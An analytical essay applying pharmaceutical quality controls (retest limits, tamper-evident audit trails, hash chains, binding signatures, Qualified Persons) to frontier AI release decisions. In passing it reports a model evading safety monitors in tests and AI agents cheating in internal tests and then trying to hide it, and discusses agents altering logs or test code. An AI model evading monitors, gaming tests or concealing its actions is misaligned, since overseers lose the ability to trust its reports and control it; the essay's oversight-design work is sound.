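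Under ISO 14971, senior managers first set a policy on acceptable risk, and the development team turns it into criteria in a written plan. For each hazardous situation, the team estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, adds protections, and estimates the remaining risk. Once each of these risks is acceptable, the team must weigh them together, as the "overall residual risk", against the benefits of using the device. If the overall risk is too high, the manufacturer must add protections, restrict the intended use or abandon the device. Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer also reviews whether it carried out the plan, and people with the appropriate authority sign the report.

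The combined judgement is necessary because several small risks can add up to a large one. BSI also gives the example of a single protection that controls two independent risks. An AI laboratory might likewise assess cyberattacks and sabotage separately but rely on the same monitoring system for both. If a model can sometimes evade the monitors, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests, several safety arguments weaken at once, and separate ratings would not reveal this.

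The current edition of ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to put the evaluation method and the criteria for overall risk in the risk management plan. The previous edition let them compare overall risk with their criteria first, then consider the benefits if it failed, and it was unclear which criteria applied. BSI warns that a risk chart, a coloured grid of likelihood and severity, is not a sufficient criterion.

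Anthropic's Risk Reports must also assess the overall risk, but the company's policy does not set in advance a level of risk that would rule out a release. Other fields normally set such a limit beforehand. Ziosi and colleagues include setting criteria in the planning stage, before risk analysis, and find that emerging safety practices for frontier AI are often inconsistent with established risk management.

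A developer can easily write that the overall risk is acceptable without assessing it. An outsider learns more from that statement if the record also contains an earlier, dated criterion that the candidate could have failed.

### Retesting until a sample passes

A criterion offers little protection if staff can repeat the test until they get the result they want. The drug industry calls this "testing into compliance". A company gets an out-of-specification result, meaning one outside the limits set for the product. It tests again, perhaps several times, then releases the batch on a passing result and disregards the failure.

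The leading ruling on retesting failed samples is *U.S. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc* (1993), from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. When a chemical test failed and a laboratory investigation found no cause, Barr, a generic drug maker, had two more analysts retest the same sample. If both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the limits, Barr released the batch. For example, if the minimum was 90 per cent of the labelled dose, a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91 per cent would pass. Judge Alfred Wolin held that Barr could not rely on this procedure, and that other companies' use of it made no difference.

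Wolin also rejected the government's position that every failing result meant a failed batch, because an analyst can make a mistake or an instrument can malfunction. A company had to investigate before retesting and could discard the result if it identified a laboratory error. If the investigation was inconclusive, the company could do more tests, but its procedure had to set in advance the point at which testing stopped and someone judged the batch. Wolin declined to set a universal number of retests. An FDA inspector had testified that five passes out of six would not be enough to overcome a failure, but seven out of eight possibly would.

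According to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*, FDA managers sent a summary of the ruling to the agency's district offices that spring and included parts of it in a revised inspection guide in August. The FDA's current guidance on out-of-specification results, which is not itself binding but interprets the binding GMP rules, contains these main safeguards:

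- The company sets the maximum number of retests in advance and does not change it in response to the results.
- It can invalidate a result only if it documents an event that could reasonably have caused it.
- It keeps all the original data, even when it has identified an error.
- It gives the quality unit every individual result, including the failures.

The guidance also shows that an average alone can hide a weak drug or unreliable measurements. Results of 89, 90 and 91 per cent average 90, and so do results of 80, 85 and 105. The first set suggests that the drug is weak, while the second suggests that the measurements may be unreliable.

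A failed result does not always block the batch. In one of the FDA's examples, the limits are 90 to 110 per cent and the initial result is 89.5. Seven retests then fall between 98.8 and 99.1. The investigation finds no laboratory error, but the production record and the other tests on the batch look normal. The quality unit might reasonably release the batch, but it would have to keep the 89.5 in the file and explain why that figure did not reflect the batch's quality.

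BioPharm International criticized the ruling, arguing that "peculiar judicial conclusions" and the FDA's response had turned a minor quality control problem into a major one. Yet it called testing into compliance the most significant abuse of statistical methods in this area. The complaint is a useful warning about the work that investigations require. An AI laboratory runs far too many tests to investigate every odd score, so it should reserve full investigations for the tests on which a release depends.

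### Why every run belongs in the record

A language model's test scores vary from run to run. The model usually generates text partly at random, so it can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. Another model often grades the answers, and its grades can be inconsistent too.

Suppose an unacceptable model has a 5 per cent chance of passing any single run by luck. Over ten independent runs, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Over twenty runs, the chance is about 64 per cent. If the laboratory keeps only the passing run, its record looks the same as that of a model that passed the first time, even though the full record might show nine failures as well.

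Re-runs are not completely independent, because they often use the same questions. The difficulty of those questions stays the same, so repeating them unchanged may produce fewer lucky passes than the calculation implies. But staff may also reword the prompts, change the grader or try a newer checkpoint between runs. Each variation gives the model another chance to pass by luck, so it should be included in the count. If the newer checkpoint really is better, a final test on fresh questions should confirm it.

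A laboratory could also require several passes. If it plans exactly three independent runs and the model must pass all of them, the unacceptable model's chance of passing falls to about 1 in 8,000, but a good model that passes each run 95 per cent of the time would fail about 14 per cent of the time. The laboratory has to choose between these errors before it sees the scores, because afterwards it will know which choice favours the release.

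Tests for dangerous abilities need a different way of combining runs. In these tests, a pass means the model did not show the ability, and one failure in ten can matter more than the nine passes. If a model completes an attack in 10 per cent of attempts, a user who can make twenty independent attempts has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. An average score of 10 per cent would make the model look safer than it is. For these tests, the record should include the best performance testers obtained and the number of attempts it took.

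Laboratories sometimes have good reason to replace a score, as OpenAI did when it corrected Astra's results on health questions. OpenAI left the old scores out of its public change log. Under the FDA's approach, an identified error would justify using the new scores, but OpenAI would have to keep the old ones in the file.

A complete list of runs passes the first question of the box-ticking test only if the testing software creates it automatically. Staff who compile the list by hand can leave out a failed run without leaving a trace, so the list depends on the kind of tamper-evident logs that drug makers use for their audit trails.

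### When the criteria go out of date

The main objection to fixing criteria in advance is that AI changes too quickly. Anthropic abandoned prespecified evaluations in October 2024 for this reason. Its most accurate tests changed so often that it found advance board approval impractical. Predefined tests could also miss new risks, or flag a model as dangerous well before it was. The company instead required an affirmative case, a reasoned argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous level of ability. The same revision dropped some fixed testing rules, including one on how much computing power to use to draw out a model's abilities.

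Later events support part of this objection. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so the test can no longer show whether a successor is more dangerous. Anthropic has also had trouble defining what to measure. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

However, the team writing an affirmative case can choose which tests to emphasise after seeing the scores, and even an honest team can do this without noticing. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem, that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

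One answer is to let criteria change as long as the laboratory dates and explains the change before anyone sees the results. Drug makers already work under a similar rule. The FDA accepts rare departures from a company's retesting procedure if the company records and justifies them. Before the extra tests begin, the company must also write a plan for them, subject to its quality unit's approval.

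Anthropic does something similar for its policy as a whole. The board approves changes, and the company publishes each new version by the date it takes effect, with a log of the differences. In July, for example, it explained that a model would not cross the research threshold if AI was greatly speeding up progress but other factors were slowing it enough to keep the overall pace steady. The log records the date and reasoning for this substantive choice, but not which test results the people who made it had already seen. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether they knew how their newest model would fare under the revised definition.

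Laboratories test models throughout training, so staff may always have seen some results. The record of any change to a criterion should therefore list the results its proposers already had. Later readers can then judge how much those results might have influenced the proposers.

Anthropic's objection is strong against tests written into a policy a year or more ahead, but much weaker against criteria that a laboratory writes when it signs the candidate, a few weeks before the decision, because few tests become obsolete in that time. An affirmative case can include such criteria too, if its writers record beforehand which results would defeat each claim. For example, they could specify how often the model would have to evade a monitor before they would withdraw the claim that it is unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

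If testers discover a new danger during those weeks, the laboratory should be free to tighten a limit at once or add a test, as OpenAI did when it supplemented ExploitBench with newer flaws. If the laboratory loosens a limit after a candidate has failed it, it should record the change as an override.

Criteria set before testing can still be meaningless if a laboratory sets them at a level it already expects the model to reach. A single release record would not reveal this, but an inspector could look for it by checking several years of records to see how often a criterion had delayed a release, led to a changed safeguard or stopped a candidate.

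## Audit trails: what to log and who reads it

A complete list of test runs depends on a log that the people running the tests cannot edit without detection. Drug makers have needed such logs since laboratory instruments began storing results on computers. Regulators require them to keep an audit trail, a secure, time-stamped log that shows who created, changed or deleted a record and preserves the earlier values. An AI laboratory could copy most of the technique, but it would also have to make sure that someone reads the log, which drug companies have often neglected to do.

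### What section 11.10(e) requires

The American requirement takes up three sentences in the FDA's Part 11, which contain these conditions:

- The log is secure, so the people whose work it covers cannot alter it.
- The computer generates it. An operator who has to fill in a log by hand can forget to, or choose not to.
- Every entry has a date and time.
- The log records operators' actions independently, whether or not they would have reported them.
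- It covers the creation, modification and deletion of records. Deletion is the easiest to hide, because an ordinary folder looks the same whether someone deleted a file or never saved one.
- A change must not obscure the earlier information. If an analyst corrects 89 to 91, both figures stay readable.
- The company keeps the log for at least as long as the record it describes.
- The FDA can review and copy it.

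A drug company generally keeps batch records until at least a year after the batch's expiry date. This retention rule would need some thought for AI, because a model has no expiry date and copies of published weights can stay in use indefinitely.

Section 11.10(e) requires the date and time of each action but doesn't expressly mention the operator's name, the reason for a change or any review of the log. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), fills most of these gaps. Its example is a run on a liquid chromatograph, which separates the ingredients of a sample and plots each one as a peak on a chart. Software calculates the amount of each ingredient from the size of its peak, using settings that fix where the peak starts and ends. An analyst can therefore change the settings afterwards and get a different amount from the same sample. Under the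 guidance, the audit trail should include the user's name, the date and time of the run, the settings, and the details of any recalculation. The company should also document why the analyst recalculated.

After a language model has been tested, staff can change its score by grading the same answers again with a different grading model or more lenient instructions. A log of only the final scores would not show this, so the laboratory should record which grader produced each score and keep the scores from any grader it replaced.

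### What Annex 11 and its 2025 draft add

The European Commission's Annex 11 is weaker than Part 11 in one respect, because it lets a company decide from a risk assessment whether to build an audit trail into a system. But under Annex 11, unlike Part 11, the company should document the reason for every change or deletion of GMP-relevant data and review the trail regularly. The trail must also be convertible into a generally understandable form.

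A written reason gives a later reader something to check. If an engineer excludes a test run because "the server ran out of memory", the server's records should show that it did. A reason such as "updated" or "other" is too vague to check, so it is of little use. Software that offers a short menu of reasons makes vague answers more likely.

The 2025 draft would leave little choice about whether to keep an audit trail. Any system in which users can create, change or delete data, settings or access rights should automatically log all their manual interactions. Each entry would include the user, the old and new values, and the date and time, with the time zone where relevant. When someone changes a value, the system should prompt for a reason. It should also record each event as it happens, not at the end of the process.

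Under the European Commission's draft, the log should also be on at all times, and no user should be able to edit it. If anyone can turn it off, change its settings or alter the system clock, each of these actions should create an entry, and only an administrator with no part in GMP work should be able to take them. The clock is included because someone who sets it back can make a late entry look punctual. The draft would also rule out providing the log as a flat, locked file, since reviewers and inspectors need to search and sort it.

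### Nine properties of a trustworthy record

Regulators use the acronym ALCOA for the properties they expect of data: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available, which the European draft's glossary describes as implicit in the first five. The examples below apply each property to tests of an AI model.

| Property | Example |
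|---|---|
| Attributable | The log names the engineer who repeated a test, not a team account called "evals". |
| Legible | An inspector can read the results without the laboratory's in-house software. |
| Contemporaneous | The testing software enters a score when the run ends, not when someone drafts the report a week later. |
| Original | The laboratory keeps the model's full answers, or an exact copy, as well as the score. |
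| Accurate | If the log gives a score for 200 questions, the file contains 200 answers. |
| Complete | The run that crashed halfway appears with the runs that finished. |
| Consistent | All machines use the same clock, so the order of events is clear. |
| Enduring | The log survives when the laboratory closes the cloud account that ran the tests. |
| Available | Three years later, someone can still find every run on a given candidate. |

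These are aims, and a company could put all nine in a policy without changing anything it does. They are more useful for identifying what a particular record lacks. The FDA's guidance points out that the number 23 is meaningless without a unit such as milligrams. A refusal rate of 91 per cent means little unless the record also identifies the questions, the candidate model, the grader and the safeguards that were on.

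### What investigators have found in drug companies' logs

In 2005, FDA investigators at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, compared the company's paper test records with the data on its laboratory computers and found that staff had turned failing results into passing ones, for example by changing sample weights and recalculating chromatograms. The computers still held traces of the original results, but the quality unit had released batches without reviewing the electronic data or the audit trails. Able recalled all its products and went bankrupt, and four former employees later pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

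The FDA later applied the same method to factory equipment. At the manufacturer Apollo, data from a production machine's control panel showed that workers had made up batch data, according to Citeline's *Human-Machine Interface Ratted On Apollo Workers Who Fibbed Batch Data*. The agency issued an import alert, which lets border officials detain a company's products, and then a warning letter. At both companies, the machines had stored evidence of what happened, but no one examined it until an outside investigator did.

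Other companies turned off their audit trails. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) lists this among the findings in FDA warning letters since 2014, along with discarded results and batch records that reviewers signed without reviewing.

More recent letters describe similar failures. In April 2026, the FDA wrote to Ava Inc., an Illinois drug maker, about an inspection the previous October. According to FDA's *Ava Inc. MARCS-CMS 721180* (2026), staff shared a username and password for the liquid chromatographs that tested for impurities, so a log could not show who had run a test. Analysts had administrator privileges that let them change and delete data. The investigators found deleted test sequences still in a computer's recycle bin.

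Ava's analysts also ran "trial injections", putting some of the actual sample through the instrument before the official test. In one case, the trial results fell outside the limits, and the analyst repeated the test, got a passing result and reported only that one. Ava's written instructions for its gas chromatograph encouraged this testing into compliance by requiring a trial run and excluding the result from the raw data. A system activity log listed runs made between October 2023 and October 2025 from the position that analysts used for trials. Anyone who had searched the log could have discovered the practice two years earlier, but Ava had no written procedure for reviewing audit trails.

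Four days before the Ava letter, the FDA wrote to another manufacturer, Fareva Amboise. The agency asked whether every user had a unique name and password, how the company would prevent undocumented changes to data, and how it reviewed its audit trails, according to *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion*, by ECA Academy, which trains drug-quality staff. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA also faulted the quality unit at Genzyme, a well-known biotechnology company, for failing to oversee data integrity.

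FDA warning letters are good evidence that a company can have the right software but nobody assigned to read its logs. They cover only companies where the FDA found serious violations, so they can't show how common these problems are or how often a log has deterred someone from altering a result.

### Who should read the log, and when

Under the FDA's 2018 guidance, the people who review a record should also review its audit trail, much as a reviewer of a paper record would look at the crossings-out. The quality unit must evaluate test data before it releases a batch, so the audit trail for that data also needs review before release. Where the GMP rules don't set how often to review the data, the company should decide based on risk and its knowledge of the process, as ECA Academy's *FDA Data Integrity and Compliance with CGMP Guidance for Industry finalised* explains.

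Europe's draft is much the same on timing. Review should come before batch release unless the company can justify finding unwarranted changes later, and the Qualified Person should have the results when certifying the batch. Reviewers should not have been directly involved in the work. The draft also says that reading every entry may not be effective, so reviewers should look for signs of trouble, such as repeated activities, omissions and unauthorised departures from the process, and check the reasons people gave for changes.

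For a model release, someone outside the testing team could search the log for a handful of patterns before the approvers meet:

- tests that staff ran more often than planned
- runs that stopped early or have no result
- scores that someone excluded or corrected
- changes to a grader, question set or pass criterion after the first score came in
- periods when the log was off or unexpectedly empty

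A good review record would list the searches the reviewer made, the entries they questioned and the answers they received. An initialled line reading "audit trail reviewed" would be box-ticking. With the fuller record, an approver could see, for example, that the reviewer had asked why one cyberattack test ran nine times instead of three, and judge whether the explanation was convincing.

To catch problems promptly, reviewers also need to know what to look for. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, during the events that led to the Hugging Face breach, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A list of search patterns would need regular additions from incidents like this one.

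### How a chain of hashes exposes changes

Even a careful reviewer may be reading a log that someone has doctored. Passwords and permissions keep most staff from editing it, but a system administrator can usually get round them. Software engineers can make such edits visible, even when they can't prevent them, by chaining the entries together with hashes, the short digital fingerprints that can also identify a candidate. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it.

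In a simplified version that is easy to follow by hand, each entry's hash is the last three digits of the sum (7 × the previous hash) + (31 × the number in the new entry). The chain starts with a hash of zero.

| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal test, first run: 87 per cent | 0 × 7 + 87 × 31 = 2,697 | 697 |
| 2 | Refusal test, second run: 94 per cent | 697 × 7 + 94 × 31 = 7,793 | 793 |
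| 3 | Employee number 92 approves the release | 793 × 7 + 92 × 31 = 8,403 | 403 |

The candidate failed its first run because it scored 87 per cent and the pass mark was 90. Someone later changes the 87 to 91 to hide this. Anyone who recalculates the hash for entry 1 now gets 821, which does not match the stored hash of 697. The forger can replace the stored hash with 821, but then the hash for entry 2 comes to 661 instead of 793. If the forger corrects that as well, the hash for entry 3 comes to 479 instead of 403.

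Once the forger has recalculated all three, the log contains no contradictions. The only remaining evidence of the change is the original final hash, 403. If the laboratory gave that number to an outsider on the day of the approval, the outsider can later recalculate the chain, get 479, and know that someone has altered the log.

The rule in this example has only a thousand possible results, so a forger could easily find a false entry that produces the right hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results and takes in every character of the entry, including names and times. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

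Depositing a hash takes almost no effort and reveals no test results, because nobody can reconstruct the log from it. A laboratory could send the hash to a regulator or an auditor, or publish it. A deposit protects only the entries made before it, so timing matters. A deposit made when the laboratory signs the candidate and sets its pass criteria would prove that the criteria came before the results. The laboratory could make further deposits when testing ends and when the executives approve the release.

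### What the chain cannot detect

If no outsider holds a hash, whoever controls the log can rewrite it from the first entry, as the forger did to reach 479. They can also delete entries from the end. In the example, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain after the approval is removed.

Entries that were false from the start are a harder problem, because a hash chain would preserve them unchanged. RAPS describes a warning letter about a microbiologist who recorded that routine samples had been collected, then admitted under questioning that nobody had taken them. The FDA put all drugs from that plant on an import alert in April 2026.

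The chain also cannot reveal an entry that nobody made. ECA Academy's *FDA Warning Letter* (2026) reports that an FDA investigator found two garbage bags of torn analytical records, including chromatograph results, at an Indian contract laboratory. For one study, the official records contained only handwritten values.

Investigators can find missing entries by comparing the log with another record of the same work. At Ava, the audit trail for an infrared spectrometer showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, but the daily usage log listed drug tests on those days. An analyst said the system often crashed. Either the audit trail had failed or the tests had never taken place, and the audit trail alone would not have revealed the problem.

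AI laboratories can already check the release log against a second record, because the software that allocates processors to staff records every job. If the job records show eleven runs of a weapons test and the release log shows ten, somebody has to account for the eleventh. Hiding a run would require falsifying both systems, which different teams usually manage.

### Logging approvals beside technical events

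Most AI developers already use software that tracks training runs, code changes and test scores. This software often doesn't record who approved a change, on what conditions and why, and those facts end up scattered across emails and tickets. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes putting both kinds of information in one hash-chained log.

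Their design has three types of entry for human decisions. An approval authorises something, such as a deployment. A waiver permits a departure from a standard control, within stated limits of time or scope. An attestation states that something is true, for instance that an evaluation is complete. Each entry records who owns the decision, the reason for it, any conditions, the model or dataset concerned, and references to the supporting documents.

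Because these entries are in sequence with the technical ones, a reader can see whether an approval came before or after deployment and whether it covered the version that staff had tested. An organisation could also require approval before deployment. With a log like this for GPT-6 Astra, an investigator could look up who in OpenAI's leadership approved the release and when, details that the company's public account does not include.

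Ojewale and colleagues also built part of the design as a free software library. One component attaches to common training software and records the start of a run, its settings, its scores and its end. Another records requests to a running model and its responses, by default as hashes and technical details instead of full text. People enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line tool. A checking function recalculates the SHA-256 chain and reports the first entry that does not match.

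This shows that developers can add such a log without rebuilding their systems, but it is much weaker evidence that the log would improve accountability. The paper's two cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts clinical notes, are invented. The paper does not examine how engineers, auditors or regulators would use the log, and it leaves to future research whether the log's existence would change anyone's behaviour. The software was built for companies that adapt existing models, so it has not been tested at the volume of a frontier laboratory.

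The prototype also has a security gap. It stores a simple hash chain in a file, although the full design allows for digital signatures and for depositing evidence with an outside service. Someone able to rewrite the whole file could recalculate every hash, and the checking function would not detect the change. A laboratory that adopted the library would need to add the outside deposit. It would also need a deployment system that will not run without a logged approval, since otherwise an executive could approve a release in a meeting and nobody might record it.

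### When AI agents write the code and run the tests

The medical rules are worded for human users. Section 11.10(e) covers "operator entries and actions", and the European draft covers "manual user interactions". In AI laboratories, agents now write much of the code and run many of the tests, so a log that followed this wording literally could leave out most of the work.

The log should attribute an agent's actions just as it does a person's. Each entry should identify the model version behind the agent, the instructions it was following and the employee who started it. If a whole team runs its agents through one account, the laboratory has the same attribution problem as with Ava's shared login.

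Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in 2026, AI agents in internal tests cheated and then tried to hide it. An agent's own report of its work is therefore poor evidence, and the log has to be kept where the agent cannot add to it or change it.

The usual way to log an agent's actions is to pass its commands through a separate service that records each command and its result. The service runs on different machines with different passwords, and it can add log entries but has no function for editing or deleting them. The file can also include the agent's own summary, labelled as such, so that a reviewer can compare it with the service's record. Depositing a hash of the log with an outside auditor is particularly useful here, because an agent that broke into the laboratory's systems could rewrite the log but not the auditor's copy of the hash.

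Even if an agent cannot alter the log, an agent that maintains the testing software could make it report wrong results, which the log would then store. The laboratory should therefore require a person to approve changes to testing and logging code, and should attach the hash of the testing code to each result. These protections can also lapse by accident. Ava told the FDA that a software update had allowed users to bypass its access restrictions.

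The log also becomes harder to read. Ojewale and colleagues warn that a busy system can generate millions of records, and a few hundred agents would produce far more than any reviewer could read. Software will have to do much of the searching, and the European draft encourages such tools. A laboratory should not use the candidate model for this, because its own release is in question. People should also read a random sample of the entries the software does not flag, because it may consistently miss one kind of problem.

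### Which events are worth logging

An entry belongs in the release log if it might have changed the decision or could contradict another record. Most of what happens in a laboratory meets neither condition. The table sorts the main kinds of event by these two conditions.

| Put in the release log | Keep elsewhere or leave out |
|---|---|
| The candidate's hash, and any replacement of the candidate | Routine measurements from each step of training |
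| The pass criteria, and any later change to them | Early drafts of test questions |
| The start and end of every run of a test on which the release depends | Tests that engineers run for debugging, as long as nobody cites them as evidence |
| Changes to graders, questions or testing code after testing begins | Other code changes, which the code archive already records |
| Results that someone excluded or corrected, with the reason | Full transcripts of the model's answers |
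| Formal objections, and the replies to them | Everyday messages between staff |
| Approvals, waivers and their conditions | Calendar entries and meeting invitations |
| Changes to who can edit, pause or manage the log | Each command that an agent runs |
| The deployment itself, with the hash of what went live | Ordinary requests from users after launch |

An investigator may still need the transcripts and agent commands as evidence. The laboratory can store them in a separate archive and put only the archive's hash in the release log. Anyone can then use the hash to confirm that the archive is unchanged, and a reader looking for an approval doesn't have to search through the archive.

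Runs labelled as debugging need scrutiny because they may be real tests. Ava's trial injections, for example, were supposedly only equipment checks. If a run uses the candidate model and the same questions as a test the release depends on, it should count as a run of that test, whatever the engineer intended.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that the record should also cover the earlier choices that made it inevitable, such as which evaluations staff ran and which incidents they classed as minor. Both examples deserve an entry. If a laboratory drops a planned test, no run will appear in the log, so the decision to drop it is the only trace. If staff class an incident as minor, senior people may never hear of it. But logging every earlier choice would be impractical and would make the few that mattered hard to find.

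It is better to log formal objections, and make them easy to file, than to log everyday messages. Leaving those messages out will miss some real disagreements, but staff who knew that every message went into a permanent record would probably raise their doubts by phone or in person instead. Ojewale and colleagues also caution that logs should not become an excuse for surveillance of workers.

If a release depends on 200 tests and staff run each one five times, the log will hold 2,000 start and end entries. Changes, objections and approvals might add a few hundred more. One person could search the log in a day and follow up any unusual entries before the approvers meet.

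## Signatures: who signs, for what and with what consequence

After someone has searched the log and questioned the odd entries, the people approving a release have to sign for it. A signature can prove who approved a record and make that person answerable for the approval. The FDA's Part 11 mostly covers proof of identity, and an AI laboratory could copy it with ordinary software. Software can't make the signer answerable, because that depends on the law and on the signer's position in the company.

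### How Part 11 ties a signature to a person

Under Part 11, an electronic signature can be any series of symbols that a person enters into a computer and intends to be as binding as a handwritten signature. The main rules are in four sections of the eCFR text.

Section 11.50 requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. All of this must appear whenever someone displays or prints the record. Without the meaning, a reader could not tell whether the person had written a safety report, checked it or authorised a release based on it.

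Section 11.70 requires signatures to be linked to their records so that nobody can cut out a signature, copy it or move it to another record "by ordinary means". A picture of a signature is not enough, because it can be pasted into a different file in seconds. An AI laboratory could instead have each approver sign the hash of the release record with a private cryptographic key. The signature would then fail verification if someone attached it to another candidate's record or edited a test score after the approver signed.

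Under section 11.100, each electronic signature belongs to one person and may not be reused by, or reassigned to, anyone else. The company must verify a person's identity before issuing the signature, and must certify to the FDA that it intends its electronic signatures to be as binding as handwritten ones. That certification makes it harder for an employee to argue later that clicking a button was not signing.

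Section 11.200 requires at least two identification components, such as a user code and a password, unless the signature relies on biometrics. Someone who signs several records in one unbroken session needs both components for the first signature and only one for the rest. The company must also run the system so that using another person's signature would take at least two people working together. A shared login like the one at Ava defeats this rule, because everyone who uses it already has both components.

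The edition of Annex 11 in force in the EU is looser. The European Commission expects a signature to have the same effect inside the company as a handwritten one, to stay linked to its record and to include the time and date, but the annex does not mention the signature's meaning. Part 11 Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11* reproduces the 2025 draft revision, which would have systems prompt for the meaning where applicable and require users to log in again in full when they sign. A PIN, a smart card alone or an earlier login would not be acceptable.

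That last requirement would be useful in a laboratory where staff hand much of their work to AI agents. An agent working in an executive's open session might be able to click "approve" on the executive's behalf, unless the system required a fingerprint or a password that the agent did not have.

The draft would also require that a signed record either cannot be changed or clearly appears as unsigned after a change. For people who still sign on paper, it suggests printing the hash of the electronic record on the signature page, which a board of directors could do at its next meeting.

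### What a signature leaves open

These rules let an investigator establish that the head of safety signed a particular file at 14:32 on a Tuesday, but not whether that person read the file, understood it or was free to refuse to sign. A director who opens a 300-page file and approves it two minutes later can comply with all four sections.

Section 11.10(j) comes closest to dealing with responsibility, because it requires written policies that hold individuals accountable for actions taken under their signatures. But its stated purpose is to deter falsification, and the company writes the policies itself.

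A log of when each signer opened the file would reveal an approval given after two minutes, but not whether someone who kept the file open longer had read it. The wording of the signature can provide a stronger check. "Approved" is too vague for anyone to prove false, so a laboratory could instead have each signer make a statement that other evidence might later contradict.

| Signer | Statement | Evidence that could contradict it |
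|---|---|---|
| Head of testing | "This file lists every run of the planned tests on this candidate." | The processor records show another run. |
| Safety reviewer | "I have read the full cyberattack results, and all my objections are attached." | The reviewer never opened the results. |
| Head of security | "The monitors described here were running on the date shown." | The server logs show that they were off. |
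| Executive | "I have considered the attached objections, accept the remaining risk and authorise general release." | One of the objections arrived after the executive signed. |

The wording of each signature should also match the signer's authority. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend a deployment but cannot refuse one, so its chair should sign a recommendation and the chief executive or delegate should sign the approval. If both signed as approvers, a later reader might think either could have stopped the release.

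### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review

A dispute at OpenAI shows what can happen when an approval rests on someone's word. In May 2026, a federal court in Oakland, California, heard recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's change to a for-profit business (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Murati testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

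The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023, according to a *New Yorker* report cited in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Murati said she later checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. According to a summary of the testimony by AI Directory, a website about AI products, she made sure the board reviewed the model anyway.

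This is one side's account. Murati now runs a rival AI company, and Musk, who brought the case, owns another. The reports describe what people told each other and mention no signed exemption.

If OpenAI had required a signed exemption to skip the review, Murati could have looked for an entry with the lawyer's name, the date, the release candidate and the legal reason. If she had found none, the model would have had to go to the board for review, whatever anyone remembered saying. A deployment system could enforce this by refusing to launch a candidate unless it had a completed review or an exemption signed by someone authorized to grant it.

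A signed record would have shown what the lawyers decided, so the safety review would not have depended on Murati's decision to check. It would not have shown whether Altman lied or misunderstood the lawyers, which is the more serious question about his conduct.

### Why a Qualified Person's signature carries weight

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a company to have at least one Qualified Person before it can get a licence to manufacture medicines in the EU. The Qualified Person certifies in a register that each batch complies with the law and the product's authorisation, and the company must keep the register available to inspectors for at least five years. Candidates normally need a degree of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or medicine, and two years of practical experience in testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer.

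The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) adds that a company should not release a batch for sale until the Qualified Person has certified it. Until then, the batch stays at the factory or goes under quarantine to another approved site.

A Qualified Person who signs carelessly risks suspension, which a member state may impose as soon as it opens disciplinary proceedings. Qualified Persons also have some protection if they refuse to sign. The employer must give them what they need to do the job, and must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces one unexpectedly. A company that dismissed a Qualified Person for rejecting a batch could therefore expect the regulator to ask why.

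The protection is limited because a Qualified Person often works for the company whose batches they certify, and a licence holder with the right qualifications can act as their own Qualified Person.

The Qualified Person certifies personally but can delegate most of the checks. Under Annex 16, they must personally ensure that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification is in the register. They are responsible for 21 further matters but can delegate the work, which includes checking that the test results meet the specification and that staff have finished any investigations. The European Commission accepts that they will have to rely on the company's quality system, but expects them to have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded.

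An executive who approves a frontier model is in much the same position, since nobody can personally repeat several weeks of tests. The executive could still be expected to have grounds for trusting the people who ran them. For example, the executive could choose one important test at random, read the model's raw answers, and record what they showed.

The executive would also be responsible for more than the Qualified Person is. Under Annex 16, the Qualified Person is responsible only for whether each batch conforms, while the company that holds the marketing authorisation is ultimately responsible for the medicine's safety over its lifetime.

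A new EU directive will repeal the 2001 directive (GMP Compliance, *EU Pharma Package*), but the role of Qualified Person will survive. The European Parliament approved the reform on 25 November 2026 (Euronews, *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?*, 2026). The conditions for becoming a Qualified Person will move to an annex but will not become much easier to meet (GMP Compliance, *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*).

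An AI laboratory could create a similar post now, but no authority could suspend the person who held it. The laboratory could copy some of the protection itself, for instance by letting only the board remove the signer and by promising to notify an outside body of any removal.

### The Park doctrine and responsibility without a signature

In the US, a company's quality unit approves each batch, and the law has no Qualified Person role. The main personal threat to senior managers is a criminal rule known as the Park doctrine.

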